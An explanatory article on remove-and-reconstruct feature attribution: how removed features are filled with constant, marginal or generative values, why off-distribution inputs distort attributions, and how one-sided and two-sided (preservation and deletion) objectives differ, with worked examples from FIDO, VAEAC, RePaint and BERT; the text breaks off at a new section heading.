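# Remove-and-reconstruct feature attribution: regenerating removed features, and whether two-sided designs reduce off-distribution error

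## What does it mean to remove a feature, and what can go wrong?

Remove-and-reconstruct feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the output of a trained machine-learning model. Feature attribution identifies which parts of the input mattered to a single prediction, and how much. These parts, called features, may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. An attribution method gives each feature a score, or picks out a small set of features as the explanation. Many methods do this by removing features and measuring how the output changes.

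Crude removal produces inputs unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's output may reflect little of what it learned. Remove-and-reconstruct methods therefore use a second, generative model to fill the gap with plausible content. One-sided designs test only the features they keep, while two-sided designs, such as Double-sided Remove and Reconstruct (DoRaR, October 2023), also test the remaining features.

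The explained model is the trained model whose output we want to explain. It is usually a classifier, and the attribution method does not change it. A mask is a list with a one for each feature to keep and a zero for each feature to remove. For a loan model with the columns income, age and debt, the mask (1, 0, 1) keeps income and debt and removes age.

### Why removal means replacement

The loan model needs three numbers and cannot run on two. A convolutional network has the same problem with images. It slides filters across an unbroken grid of pixels, so we cannot leave a "hole" in the image, as Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. We have to replace the removed features with other values, which are called the fill.

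A few kinds of model can make predictions without all their features. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and can process any subset of them. TabPFN, a model for tables, accepts missing values, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses this ability to remove columns directly. TabPFN also takes its training data as part of its input, so dropping a column and refitting takes little computation. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (2024) uses this property. Refitting removes a feature completely, but the result describes a new predictor rather than the one that made the original prediction.

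In *Explaining by Removing* (2020), Covert, Lundberg and Lee showed that three choices are enough to specify 26 published explanation methods:

- **Removal:** how the method takes features away, which for most models means choosing a fill.
- **Output:** which quantity the method watches. Often this is the probability of one class for one input. It can also be the model's error against the true label, on one input or over a whole dataset, or the gap between the outputs on the masked and the full input.
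- **Summary:** how the method condenses the results. With d features there are 2^d possible masks, far too many to report. The simplest summary removes one feature at a time and records the drop. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. Other methods search for a small set of features that keeps the output high on its own, or a small set whose removal brings it down.

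Any way of removing features can be combined with any model output and any way of summarising the results, so some well-known methods are closely related. Extremal Perturbations and FIDO-CA both search for a small set of image regions that preserves the prediction, but Extremal Perturbations blurs the rest of the image and FIDO-CA fills it in with a generative model. Reconstruction is therefore a choice about removal, while judging the leftover features as well as the kept ones is a choice about the summary. A method can do either without the other, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

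Covert and colleagues also say that an operation counts as removing features only if its result doesn't depend on the values removed. Blurring doesn't meet this condition, because a blurred photograph of a mountain still shows a mountain.

### Constant, marginal and conditional fill

Suppose we remove the feature "years in work" for a 22-year-old applicant. A constant fill replaces it with a fixed value, such as zero or the dataset mean. A marginal fill draws a value from the data without regard to the remaining features, so it may give the 22-year-old 35 years of work. A conditional fill draws from the distribution of the missing value given the remaining features, here the work histories of 22-year-olds. With marginal and conditional fills, the method averages the model's output over many draws.

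Ignoring the kept features can produce combinations that never occur, such as the 22-year-old with 35 years in work, even when each value is ordinary. Real data occupy only a small region of all possible inputs, called the data manifold. Constant and marginal fills easily fall outside it, while a perfect conditional fill stays on it by definition. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that marginal and conditional fills agree only when the features are independent.

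Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over the conditional distribution is the only removal method consistent with the axioms of probability. It is also the hardest to compute, because nobody knows the true distribution of, for example, the missing half of a photograph. KernelSHAP, a widely used tool for estimating Shapley values, uses marginal fill instead.

### Two features that are always equal

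A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose two binary features are always equal in the data, so only (0,0) and (1,1) occur, each half the time. A model g outputs a probability, and training has fixed g(1,1) = 1 and g(0,0) = 0 but has not constrained g(0,1).

We can explain the output for the input (1,1) by removing the first feature. Marginal fill replaces it with 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so the average output is (1 + g(0,1))/2. The original output is 1, so the feature's importance is the drop of (1 − g(0,1))/2.

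| Fill for the first feature | Average output after removal | Importance | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (zero) | g(0,1) | 1 − g(0,1) | 0 to 1 |
| Marginal | (1 + g(0,1))/2 | (1 − g(0,1))/2 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Conditional | g(1,1) = 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two training runs on the same data could produce one model with g(0,1) = 0.1 and another with g(0,1) = 0.9. The models would agree on every input that occurs, but marginal fill would give the feature an importance of 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second. This difference is off-distribution error, the part of an attribution that comes from the explained model's arbitrary behaviour on inputs unlike its training data.

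Conditional fill removes the error, because a second feature equal to 1 guarantees a first feature equal to 1. But by symmetry both features get an importance of zero, although the output depends on at least one of them. The zeros come from how importance is summarized. A different summary, the Shapley value, credits each feature with 0.25, because the average output is 0.5 with no features known, learning either feature raises it to 1, and learning the other then adds nothing. Conditional fill also gives the same answer whether g uses only the first feature, only the second or both, since those models differ only on inputs that never occur.

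### What trained models do with masked inputs

Off-distribution error can be large because real networks often respond strongly to strange inputs instead of staying neutral. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a handwritten-digit classifier that was 91% confident about an image of random noise.

Jain and colleagues studied the effect systematically on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They blacked out square patches and gave the results to ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Scattered black squares do make a photograph look like a crossword, so that prediction describes the mask rather than the flatworm. Across the dataset, predictions shifted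 towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions were largely unrelated to the original content when a quarter of the image was missing.

The explanations got worse as a result. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours. LIME switches image regions on and off and fits a linear model to the outputs. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions under any two colours agreed barely more than random selections would. A vision transformer that dropped the missing patches mostly kept its original predictions, and when its prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the original.

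*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan flips the prediction to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. Any attribution computed from that flip would count the irrelevant parts as evidence for the tumour.

Different fills can give different results even without off-distribution error. Researchers commonly score an attribution by removing features in the order of their supposed importance and tracking how fast the output falls. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) ran such a test on more than 15 attribution methods and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the fill. It also proves that this happens with a linear model. When the fill is zero, the optimal methods include Integrated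 Gradients and Occlusion. When the fill is added uniform noise, the optimal methods are plain gradients and a smoothed version of them. A linear model does not behave erratically away from its data, so off-distribution error cannot explain the difference. The fill determines what a feature's importance is measured against, so changing it can change the results even when the model is well behaved.

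### Explanations that depend on accidents of training

By 2021 many authors had objected to off-distribution inputs, mostly on the general ground that distribution shift is bad. The most concrete objection came from Hooker and colleagues, who argued that when accuracy falls after features are removed, one cannot tell whether the lost information or the unfamiliar input caused the drop. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, found this argument too weak. They replied that for one particular trained model the cause is unambiguous, because the output changed when the features were replaced. They argued that asking what would have happened if the input had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training data.

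Hase and colleagues argue that when people read that a word was "important", they expect this to reflect how the model learned from data to treat that word as evidence. But when an input is unlike the training data, the model has not learned how to handle it, so its output depends heavily on the random seed that set its initial weights, the order of the training examples, and the designer's choice of architecture and settings. An explanation based on such outputs conveys a different kind of information than people expect. Hase and colleagues call it "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

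Their example is a version of BERT, a language model, trained to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the method replaces the word with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for hidden text. Every explanation therefore compares the output for the real word with the output for a lone mask token, an input that never appeared in the sentiment training. Every importance score then depends on a number that the data did not determine, as with g(0,1) above.

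Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, makes masked inputs familiar to the model. Each training batch includes a second copy of every example, with the same label, in which a random mask keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. Hase and colleagues compared models trained this way with ordinary ones, using ten random seeds for each condition. They tested the models on text with 20, 50 or 80% of the words removed at random. Counterfactual Training raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on ordinary text by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets.

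In the same experiments, the fills that hurt ordinary models' accuracy least were the mask token and a setting that blocks the model's attention to the removed words. Reconstructing those words, by averaging over replacements generated by a language model, regularly gave accuracy more than ten points below the best option. Hase and colleagues read lower accuracy as a sign of more unusual inputs, but that is doubtful here because a generated word can be natural and still reverse a sentence's meaning, which a mask token cannot do.

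Removing the supposedly important words also lowered the model's confidence less after Counterfactual Training. The difference reached 24 points on one dataset when random search chose the words. Hase and colleagues attribute this to strange inputs, which make it easy to push confidence to 0 or 1. If they are right, off-distribution error accounts for some of the good scores that explanations get on ordinary models.

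### Remedies since 2021

Hase and colleagues trained on masked inputs at four fixed levels of masking and checked only accuracy. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) later addressed both limitations. They chose a random share of words to mask in each example, from 0 to 100%, and left half of each batch unmasked. Ordinary performance did not fall on the 16 datasets they tried, although training was sometimes unstable on two synthetic tasks. They also used the models' internal activations to test statistically whether the models treated masked text like familiar text, and only the models trained with masks consistently passed. Passing does not prove that masked text is familiar to a model, because the test can only reject familiarity. The method also requires a model with an existing mask token, which text-generating models usually lack.

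*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) applies random masking to the scoring of explanations. The method fine-tunes a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs, then never removes a larger share of the input than was masked in training. The masks are random because masks chosen by the explanation method can reveal the class. In the paper's experiments, plain removal without these corrections sometimes gave random explanations higher scores than explanations that matched the known right answer.

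All of this requires retraining. Sridhar and colleagues instead freeze the model and fit only a small linear correction to its output scores, so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the full input. On their measure, which compares how often the model predicts each class with and without masking, the correction often did better than retraining. The measure is lenient because it uses only class totals, so it counts a repaired prediction the same as one that the correction has pulled back to the original class after the mask removed the real evidence.

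Qiu and colleagues still use off-distribution inputs but make them count less, multiplying each output by an estimate of how close the masked image is to the training data. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) takes the strictest position, defining feature attribution so that any use of an off-distribution input invalidates the result.

Common practice does not yet reflect any of them. In October 2026, *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for language models that reason step by step, still replaced the prompt words under study with the end-of-text token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) rejects zeros and averages as off-distribution but assumes a mask token avoids this problem. The results of Hase and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues support that assumption only for models that were trained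 on masked text.

Someone explaining a finished model as it stands cannot retrain it, and a corrected or fine-tuned copy is not quite the same model. They can still change the values that replace the removed features. The obvious way to produce these values is with a generator that approximates the conditional distribution, but Qiu and colleagues warn that an image can look realistic and still lie outside the true distribution.

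## How does a generative model replace the removed features?

A conditional fill needs a source of plausible values for the missing features. Usually many different values are plausible, so the method has to average over them. Write K for the kept features, R for the removed ones and f for the explained model's output for the class of interest. The target quantity is

v(K) = E[ f(x_K, X_R) ], with X_R drawn from p(X_R | x_K).

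In words, v(K) is the explained model's average output over conditional fills. The importance of the removed features is the original output minus v(K).

A generator approximates the unknown distribution p with a distribution q, and the average over a few draws from q estimates the full average. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.95 for "dog" and we remove the region around the head. A generator produces five fills, which score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7. Their average is 0.70, so the region has an importance of 0.25. With only one of these fills, the importance could have been as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.75. Even with all five, the standard error is about 0.13. *PredDiff* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021) recommends resampling the drawn outputs to put a confidence interval on each score, and calls methods that inpaint only once "potentially unreliable".

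If f gives the true probability of the class given all the features, then the average v(K) is the true probability given only the kept ones. Blücher and colleagues point out that this interpretation requires a conditional fill. It also requires a calibrated classifier, one whose 80% predictions are correct 80% of the time, so they rescale the classifier's confidence first. If the classifier is overconfident, v(K) is still well defined, but it describes only how that classifier behaves.

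Some implementations average the fills first and run the classifier once on the result, instead of averaging the classifier's outputs for each fill. Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) do this in *MotionBench-XAI*, a benchmark of Shapley explanations for recordings of movement, heartbeats and sound. It saves computation but, as they note, generally gives a different number. If a hidden pixel is equally likely to be black or white, the averaged fill is grey. That can make the input implausible even when black and white are both plausible, and the classifier's response to grey may have little to do with its response to either.

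### One patch at a time

In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed measuring a feature's importance by averaging over its possible values, but they used marginal fill to keep the computation feasible. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, replaced marginal fill with conditional fill for images. To simplify the problem, they assumed that a pixel depends mostly on nearby pixels and that this dependence is the same everywhere in the image, so one small model of image patches works for every position.

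Their method slides a window of 10 by 10 pixels across the image. At each position it takes the surrounding patch of 14 by 14 pixels, treats the pixel values as jointly Gaussian, and draws ten fills for the window given the rest of the patch. It averages the class probability over the ten fills and compares the result with the original on a logarithmic scale:

weight of evidence = log₂ odds(original) − log₂ odds(after removal).

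In the dog example, the odds fall from 19:1 to about 2.3:1, which is a weight of evidence of about 3 bits. The windows overlap, so each pixel's final score is the average over all windows that contain it.

Zintgraf and colleagues compared conditional fill with marginal fill, which pasted in the same region from other photographs. Marginal fill gave high importance to pixels that are easily predicted from their neighbours, for example in a picture of a saxophone. Conditional fill concentrated the importance more closely around the object. They showed this on selected images that they describe as representative, but did not quantify the difference.

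The method is slow. An image 224 pixels wide has about 46,000 window positions, so ten fills at each require more than 460,000 runs of the classifier. Zintgraf and colleagues report 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network. The fill is also crude. Covert and colleagues describe it as an approximation to the full conditional distribution, and a border a few pixels wide shows colour and texture but very little about what the object is. The method also removes only one window at a time. If a photograph contains two dogs, removing part of one may not change the classifier's output, because the other is still there.

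### FIDO

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, addressed these problems with a method called FIDO, for "Fill-In the DropOut region". FIDO searches over masks for the whole image, so it can remove several separate regions together. It fills them with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its output from real images. Chang and colleagues used an existing inpainting network, the Contextual Attention GAN, without changing it. For one image, the procedure runs as follows:

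1. Give every pixel a keep-probability θ, starting at 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of masks by flipping a coin for each pixel, weighted by its θ.
3. For each mask, pass the kept pixels to the GAN and use its output for the removed ones.
4. Run the classifier on each completed image and record the log-odds of the class.
5. Compute the loss, which is minus the log-odds plus λ times the number of kept pixels, averaged over the batch. The usual λ is 0.001.
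6. Adjust every θ to lower the loss, and repeat for 300 batches.

The final keep-probabilities are the explanation. A pixel's probability ends near 1 if removing the pixel lowers the score, and near 0 if the generator can replace the pixel without lowering the score.

The last step needs a gradient, and a coin flip has none, because its result jumps between 0 and 1. FIDO therefore replaces each flip during training with a smooth version called the Concrete distribution. It draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

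z = sigmoid( (logit θ + logit u) / 0.1 ),

where logit θ means log(θ/(1 − θ)). Dividing by 0.1 pushes most values of z close to 0 or 1, but z still changes smoothly with θ. The gradients are slightly biased, since a relaxed mask is not quite a binary one. In exchange the search takes about one minute per image on a single graphics processor.

FIDO also suppresses speckle in two ways. It learns θ on a coarse 56-by-56 grid and enlarges the result, and it penalises differences between neighbouring cells. Both help even with the GAN, which on its own leaves small artefacts outside the object.

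FIDO averages log-odds rather than probabilities, so it does not quite compute v(K). The five dog fills have an average log-odds of 1.5 bits, while their average probability of 0.70 corresponds to 1.2 bits. The more important difference is that inpainting GANs tend to produce nearly the same fill each time for a given mask. Chang and colleagues also tried a variational autoencoder as the generator and found that its average prediction worked better than samples from it. FIDO therefore averages over many masks but hardly at all over different fills for the same mask.

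### Does the fill change FIDO's explanations?

Chang and colleagues ran FIDO with six fills on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images to explain a ResNet classifier. The dataset mean, a blurred copy of the image and random colours did not depend on the mask. An average of nearby kept pixels, the variational autoencoder and the GAN all used the kept pixels. With every fill, FIDO searched for a small region that keeps the classifier's score high, because the opposite search, for a region whose removal lowers the score, had left more artefacts.

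Each explanation was scored using the smallest box containing all pixels with θ above 0.5. The Saliency Metric crops the image to this box, enlarges the crop to full size and runs the classifier on it. The score is the logarithm of the box's share of the image (shares below 5% count as 5%) minus the logarithm of the class probability. Lower scores are better, so the metric favours small boxes that still yield a confident prediction. Localisation error is the share of images in which the box fails to match a human-drawn box around the object.

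| Fill used by FIDO | Saliency Metric (lower is better) | Localisation error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby kept pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| GAN | −0.021 | 57.0% |

The GAN is the best fill on the first measure by a wide margin and the worst on the second. On 1,971 images, the GAN version also placed the smallest share of its selected pixels outside the human-drawn box, which helps to explain the difference. Its selections mostly lie on the object but can be much smaller than it. Chang and colleagues argue from this that localisation is a poor test of an explanation, and a simple baseline supports them. A box covering the central half of every image, regardless of the classifier, has a localisation error of 46.9%.

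The Saliency Metric involves no generator, so it does not favour the GAN by construction. But it rewards compactness and doesn't test whether the filled images resembled real ones. Chang and colleagues tested this more directly by removing random pixels from 1,000 images. They reasoned that random removal should leave the object recognisable, so a good fill should keep the class probability high. The GAN and the variational autoencoder kept it much higher than the other fills did.

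They also ran a removal test on 1,533 images, replacing pixels with the GAN's fill in order of importance. FIDO with the GAN needed the fewest pixels to lower the score. This comparison is partly circular, as they acknowledge, because the same GAN produced the explanation and the test images. The other two fills that use the kept pixels also beat the simple fills on this test, although neither was used to make the test images.

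An ablation on 1,000 images separated the effect of the generator from that of the search. The comparison method was Fong and Vedaldi's earlier one, which optimises a single mask with values anywhere between 0 and 1 and blends the image with a blurred copy.

| Search | Fill | Saliency Metric | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single continuous mask | Blur | 1.097 | 61.3% |
| Single continuous mask | GAN (threshold 0.3) | 0.535 | 79.1% |
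| FIDO's sampled masks | Blur | 0.763 | 48.7% |
| FIDO's sampled masks | GAN | −0.092 | 52.1% |

The GAN improves the Saliency Metric under both searches, and sampled masks improve it under both fills. In a continuous mask, a pixel with a value of 0.4 is neither kept nor removed, so Chang and colleagues had to choose a cutoff to decide which pixels the GAN would fill. The results varied greatly with the cutoff. The table uses 0.3, which gave the best Saliency Metric of the eight values they tried. Localisation error again rises when the GAN replaces blur.

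### Generators for tables and signals

A mask can remove any of the 2^d subsets of the d features, and each subset has its own conditional distribution, so training a separate generator for each is infeasible. The simplest alternative is to fit one Gaussian distribution to all the features, since a formula then gives every conditional distribution exactly. This takes almost no computation, but it fails when the features depend on each other in ways that a Gaussian cannot represent.

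In *Variational Autoencoder with Arbitrary Conditioning* (2018), Ivanov, Figurnov and Vetrov trained a single neural network, VAEAC, to cover all the subsets. During training, one encoder takes a complete example and compresses it into a random code. A decoder uses the code and the kept features to rebuild the hidden ones. A second encoder receives only the kept features and learns to predict which codes the first would produce. After training, the second encoder replaces the first. It supplies a random code, which the decoder turns into a fill, and a new code gives a different fill. *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (2021) applied this model to Shapley values, where its ability to handle every subset is especially useful.

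Once trained, VAEAC takes little compute because each fill needs only one pass through the network. However, its accuracy varies between masks. Training hides features with random masks drawn from a distribution the user chooses, and Ivanov and colleagues note that the model has to be more precise for some masks than for others. An attribution method that uses masks rare in training gets worse fills. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) includes a variant that trains on each mask together with its complement, applied to the same example, which suits any method that needs fills on both sides of a mask.

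GAIN, a GAN for missing data, also handles arbitrary masks, but it does not learn from the true values of the features it hides. Ivanov and colleagues found that this limits GAIN when little of the input remains. Given only one horizontal line of a handwritten digit image, VAEAC could learn the distribution of the rest, but GAIN could not.

Flow matching is a newer alternative. The generator starts from random noise and moves it step by step towards realistic data, following a velocity that a network learned from straight paths between noise and real examples. Papillon and colleagues' generator takes 20 steps and resets the kept features to their proper values at each one. It therefore needs many more network passes per fill than VAEAC, which needs only one.

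They also devised a check that anyone can run before computing an explanation. It hides one part of the input, averages eight of the generator's fills for that part, and correlates the average with the true values. Two controls show whether the generator uses the visible features. One fills the hidden part with a copy of the most similar visible part, and the other runs the generator with the whole input hidden.

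Reconstruction accuracy depended strongly on what was removed. An electrocardiogram records the heart through 12 leads at once. When Papillon and colleagues hid one lead, both VAEAC and the flow model recovered it with a correlation of about 0.95, against roughly zero for both controls. When they hid a quarter of the recording on all leads, the correlation fell to 0.05 for VAEAC and 0.10 for the flow model. On recordings of people walking, both generators scored 0.96 or higher, but so did the controls, so those scores are not evidence that the generators used the kept features.

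A low correlation may mean that the generator is bad or that the kept features don't determine the missing ones, in which case even a perfect generator would score low. The electrocardiogram result could have either cause. For the environmental sound clips, both models recovered a hidden stretch of time with a correlation of about 0.3, although the control with everything hidden reached 0.75. This is clearer evidence of a bad generator, because seeing more of the clip should not make a good generator worse.

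### Generators for images

Most inpainting GANs use an encoder and a decoder to complete a masked image in a single pass. They are fast and good at continuing textures and backgrounds, but they produce nearly the same fill each time and depend heavily on the shapes of the holes in their training data.

Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022) measured this dependence by asking people which of two completed face images looked more realistic. Against their own method, *RePaint*, the GAN-based LaMa won 41.8% of the votes when the holes were wide, like those it was trained on, but 5.5% when only every second pixel in each direction remained. Attribution methods often produce scattered masks. For example, FIDO's first masks keep each grid cell with a probability of one half.

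RePaint avoids the problem by using a diffusion model that was never trained on masks. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each step. At every step, RePaint adds noise to the kept region of the original image to match the current step, then joins it to the removed region from the model's own output. The next step starts from this combined image.

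Joining a noisy copy of the kept region to the generated region works poorly on its own. In one example, the model filled a hole in a picture of a dog with matching fur that made no sense as part of the dog. The noisy copy doesn't depend on what the model has generated so far, and the later steps change too little to repair the mismatch. RePaint therefore repeatedly adds noise back to the joined image and removes it again, giving the model more chances to make the two regions fit. Lugmayr and colleagues used 250 steps with 10 repetitions, or very roughly 2,500 passes through the network for a single fill.

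This much computation matters when an attribution needs several fills for each of hundreds of masks. The benefit is that each run starts from new noise, so repeated runs can produce different content. When half or more of the image is missing, RePaint can produce a realistic completion that is very different from the original. Lugmayr and colleagues mention this as a difficulty for evaluation, but v(K) requires this kind of variety. However, the completions are not guaranteed to appear with the right frequencies, and people's votes on realism cannot show whether they do.

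Diffusion models trained to follow text prompts bring further problems. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses one such model, Stable Diffusion, to repaint the supposedly important pixels so that they show the classifier's second choice of class. This deliberately changes the content instead of sampling from p(X_R | x_K). Stable Diffusion filled isolated pixels poorly, so the method works with patches 16 pixels wide. It also repaints at most 50% of the image, because the model often just added another object when the holes were larger.

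### Generators for text

A masked language model such as BERT learns to predict hidden words from the words around them, so it already provides a conditional distribution. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, used BERT to explain classifiers of sentiment and of logical relations between sentences. Their method hides one token (a word or part of a word), obtains BERT's probability for each possible replacement, runs the classifier with each replacement, and averages the outputs weighted by those probabilities. Because the vocabulary is finite, this average can be computed for one token without random sampling.

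Computing the sum takes a lot of computation because the classifier must run once for every candidate. Kim and colleagues left out candidates with a probability below 0.00001. *Double Trouble* (2021) kept only the ten most likely, and the resulting explanations did about equally well in a removal test (0.473 against 0.478, where lower is better). The two versions still assigned somewhat different importance to individual words, with an average correlation of 0.72.

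Removing several words is harder than removing one because, with ten candidates for each position, five missing words have 100,000 combinations. *Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement* (2024) therefore scores groups of words together. It generates a chosen number of altered sentences and fills them with the most probable replacements instead of sampling, so the estimate leaves out less likely words even where they would change the output. BERT also predicts each hidden position separately, so replacements that are each likely may not make sense together. If "the film was ___" leaves both "great" and "terrible" plausible, a sentiment classifier will give opposite outputs for them, so the estimate depends on how accurate their predicted probabilities are.

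### Fixed generators and jointly trained ones

All the generators so far are fixed, meaning that their developers trained them to reproduce data and the attribution method uses them unchanged. This training doesn't involve the explained model, so two classifiers receive fills from the same distribution for the same mask. A fixed generator can be inaccurate, but we can check it against held-out data, as Papillon and colleagues do.

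Other methods, such as DoRaR, train the generator together with the feature selector. The training signal then includes the explained model's output on the reconstructed input, so the fills may no longer reflect how likely they are given the kept features. Suppose two fills are equally plausible and the explained model scores them 0.9 and 0.1. A perfect conditional generator produces each half the time, for an average score of 0.5. If training rewards only a high score, the generator will learn to produce the first fill every time, and the average becomes 0.9. The kept features then seem to determine a high score, although a low score is equally plausible. A penalty for unrealistic fills would not prevent this, since both fills are realistic.

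### The two equal features again

The example of two features that are always equal shows how much an imperfect generator matters. The input is (1,1), the model's output there is 1, and its output on the impossible input (0,1) is an accident of training. Suppose we remove the first feature and the generator wrongly fills in 0 with probability ε. The average output is (1 − ε) + ε·g(0,1), so the feature's importance is

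ε · (1 − g(0,1)).

With a perfect conditional generator, ε = 0, so there is no off-distribution error and the feature gets zero credit. Marginal fill is the case ε = 0.5. A learned generator falls between the two, and in this example the error shrinks in proportion to the generator's mistakes. Chang and colleagues likewise note that FIDO's quality cannot exceed its generator's.

The zero credit arises because conditional fill measures only what a feature adds to the features that remain. In Zintgraf and colleagues' method, a pixel gets credit only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its neighbours. Papillon and colleagues found the same effect in the electrocardiograms. The other 11 leads almost determine the missing one, so removing a lead takes away very little information. They argue that low importance for each lead is therefore the correct conditional answer.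 Low importance does not mean that the classifier ignores the leads.

A search like FIDO's treats the equal features differently. Suppose it maximises the average output minus a small penalty λ for each kept feature. Keeping both features gives 1 − 2λ. Keeping either one gives 1 − λ, because the generator restores the other. Keeping neither gives 0.5. The search therefore keeps one feature, and which one it keeps is a matter of chance.

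## What is the difference between one-sided and two-sided explanations?

A one-sided method chooses an explanation by testing either whether keeping its features preserves the output or whether removing them changes it, while a two-sided method uses both tests. FIDO keeps only one of two equal features because it tests only whether the kept features preserve the output. If it also removed the chosen feature and left the other in place, the unchanged output would show that the model can do without the chosen feature.

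Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, described the tests as two games. In the preservation game, we look for the smallest set of features that keeps the output high when we remove everything else. In the deletion game, we look for the smallest set whose removal makes the output fall. Write S for the chosen features, |S| for their number and Sᶜ for all the other features. As before, v(K) is the average output when we keep only the features K and fill in the rest. The objectives are then

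preservation: choose S to maximise v(S) − λ|S|

deletion: choose S to minimise v(Sᶜ) + λ|S|

The penalty λ stops the search from simply choosing every feature. Fong and Vedaldi themselves concentrated on deletion.

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, developed the same two ideas in parallel and called them the "smallest sufficient region" and the "smallest destroying region". Their example is a photograph of several seals. The sufficient region is tiny and shows part of one seal's face, with its whiskers, yet the classifier labels it a seal with over 90% confidence. The destroying region is much larger because it has to hide every seal.

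### OR and AND

Two small functions show where the objectives differ. Let x1 and x2 be independent fair coin flips with values 0 or 1, and suppose we want to explain the output for the input (1,1). The function x1 OR x2 outputs 1 if at least one feature is 1, while x1 AND x2 outputs 1 only if both are. To remove a feature, we flip its coin again and average the outputs.

| Features in S | OR, keep only S | OR, delete S | AND, keep only S | AND, delete S |
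|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |

For OR, keeping only x1 preserves the output, so preservation needs just one feature. Deleting only x1 changes nothing, because x2 is still 1. Deletion therefore needs both features, and even then the average output falls only to 0.75, because at least one of two fresh coin flips comes up 1 three times out of four.

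For AND, preservation needs both features, because keeping x1 alone gives an average of only 0.5. Deleting x1 alone halves the output. Deleting x2 as well lowers it by another 0.25, so the deletion search stops at one feature if λ is between 0.25 and 0.5 and deletes both if λ is below 0.25.

All four combinations of x1 and x2 are equally common, so every filled input is in distribution. Off-distribution error therefore does not cause this disagreement, and a better generator could not remove it.

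*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) describes a hybrid objective that maximises v(S) − v(Sᶜ) for a region of fixed size. If we use a small λ instead of a fixed size, the hybrid selects both features for OR and both for AND. It finds every relevant feature but doesn't show whether the features combine through OR or AND. Separate searches can distinguish the two cases, because preservation gives the smaller set for OR and deletion can give the smaller set for AND.

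### Redundant and joint evidence in real inputs

Photographs with several objects of the same class behave like OR. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares sufficiency masks with sensitivity maps on such scenes. The sensitivity maps highlight every instance because each one affects the output. The paper's own masks look different, which it attributes to the sufficiency objective, not poor localisation.

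Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, give an example that behaves like AND. A classifier of film reviews wrongly labelled the text "read book forget movie" as positive. They removed words by replacing them with "plate". Keeping "read", "forget" and "movie" was enough to preserve the positive label, but replacing any one of them made it negative, so preservation needs three words and deletion needs only one.

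When the evidence is in one part of an image, preservation and deletion objectives can select nearly the same region. For a photograph of a porcupine, Fong and colleagues searched for the best region to preserve at each size, then measured the effect of deleting it. Preserving only a region covering about 15% of the image produced a higher score than the whole image. At about 20%, deleting the region lowered the score roughly as much as blurring the entire photograph, so a second objective would have added little for this image.

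An explanation also depends on what the method counts as preserving the output. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define a sufficient set as one that keeps the original class on top, whatever its confidence. In one photograph, the classifier recognised a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels was sufficient, but its confidence was only 0.04. They then looked for a set that also met a minimum confidence and changed the class when masked. This set gave "washbasin" a confidence of 0.757, and masking it changed the prediction to "toilet seat". Matching the original 0.6 took 82% of the image, because some of the remaining pixels counted against the class.

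### Weighing sufficiency against necessity

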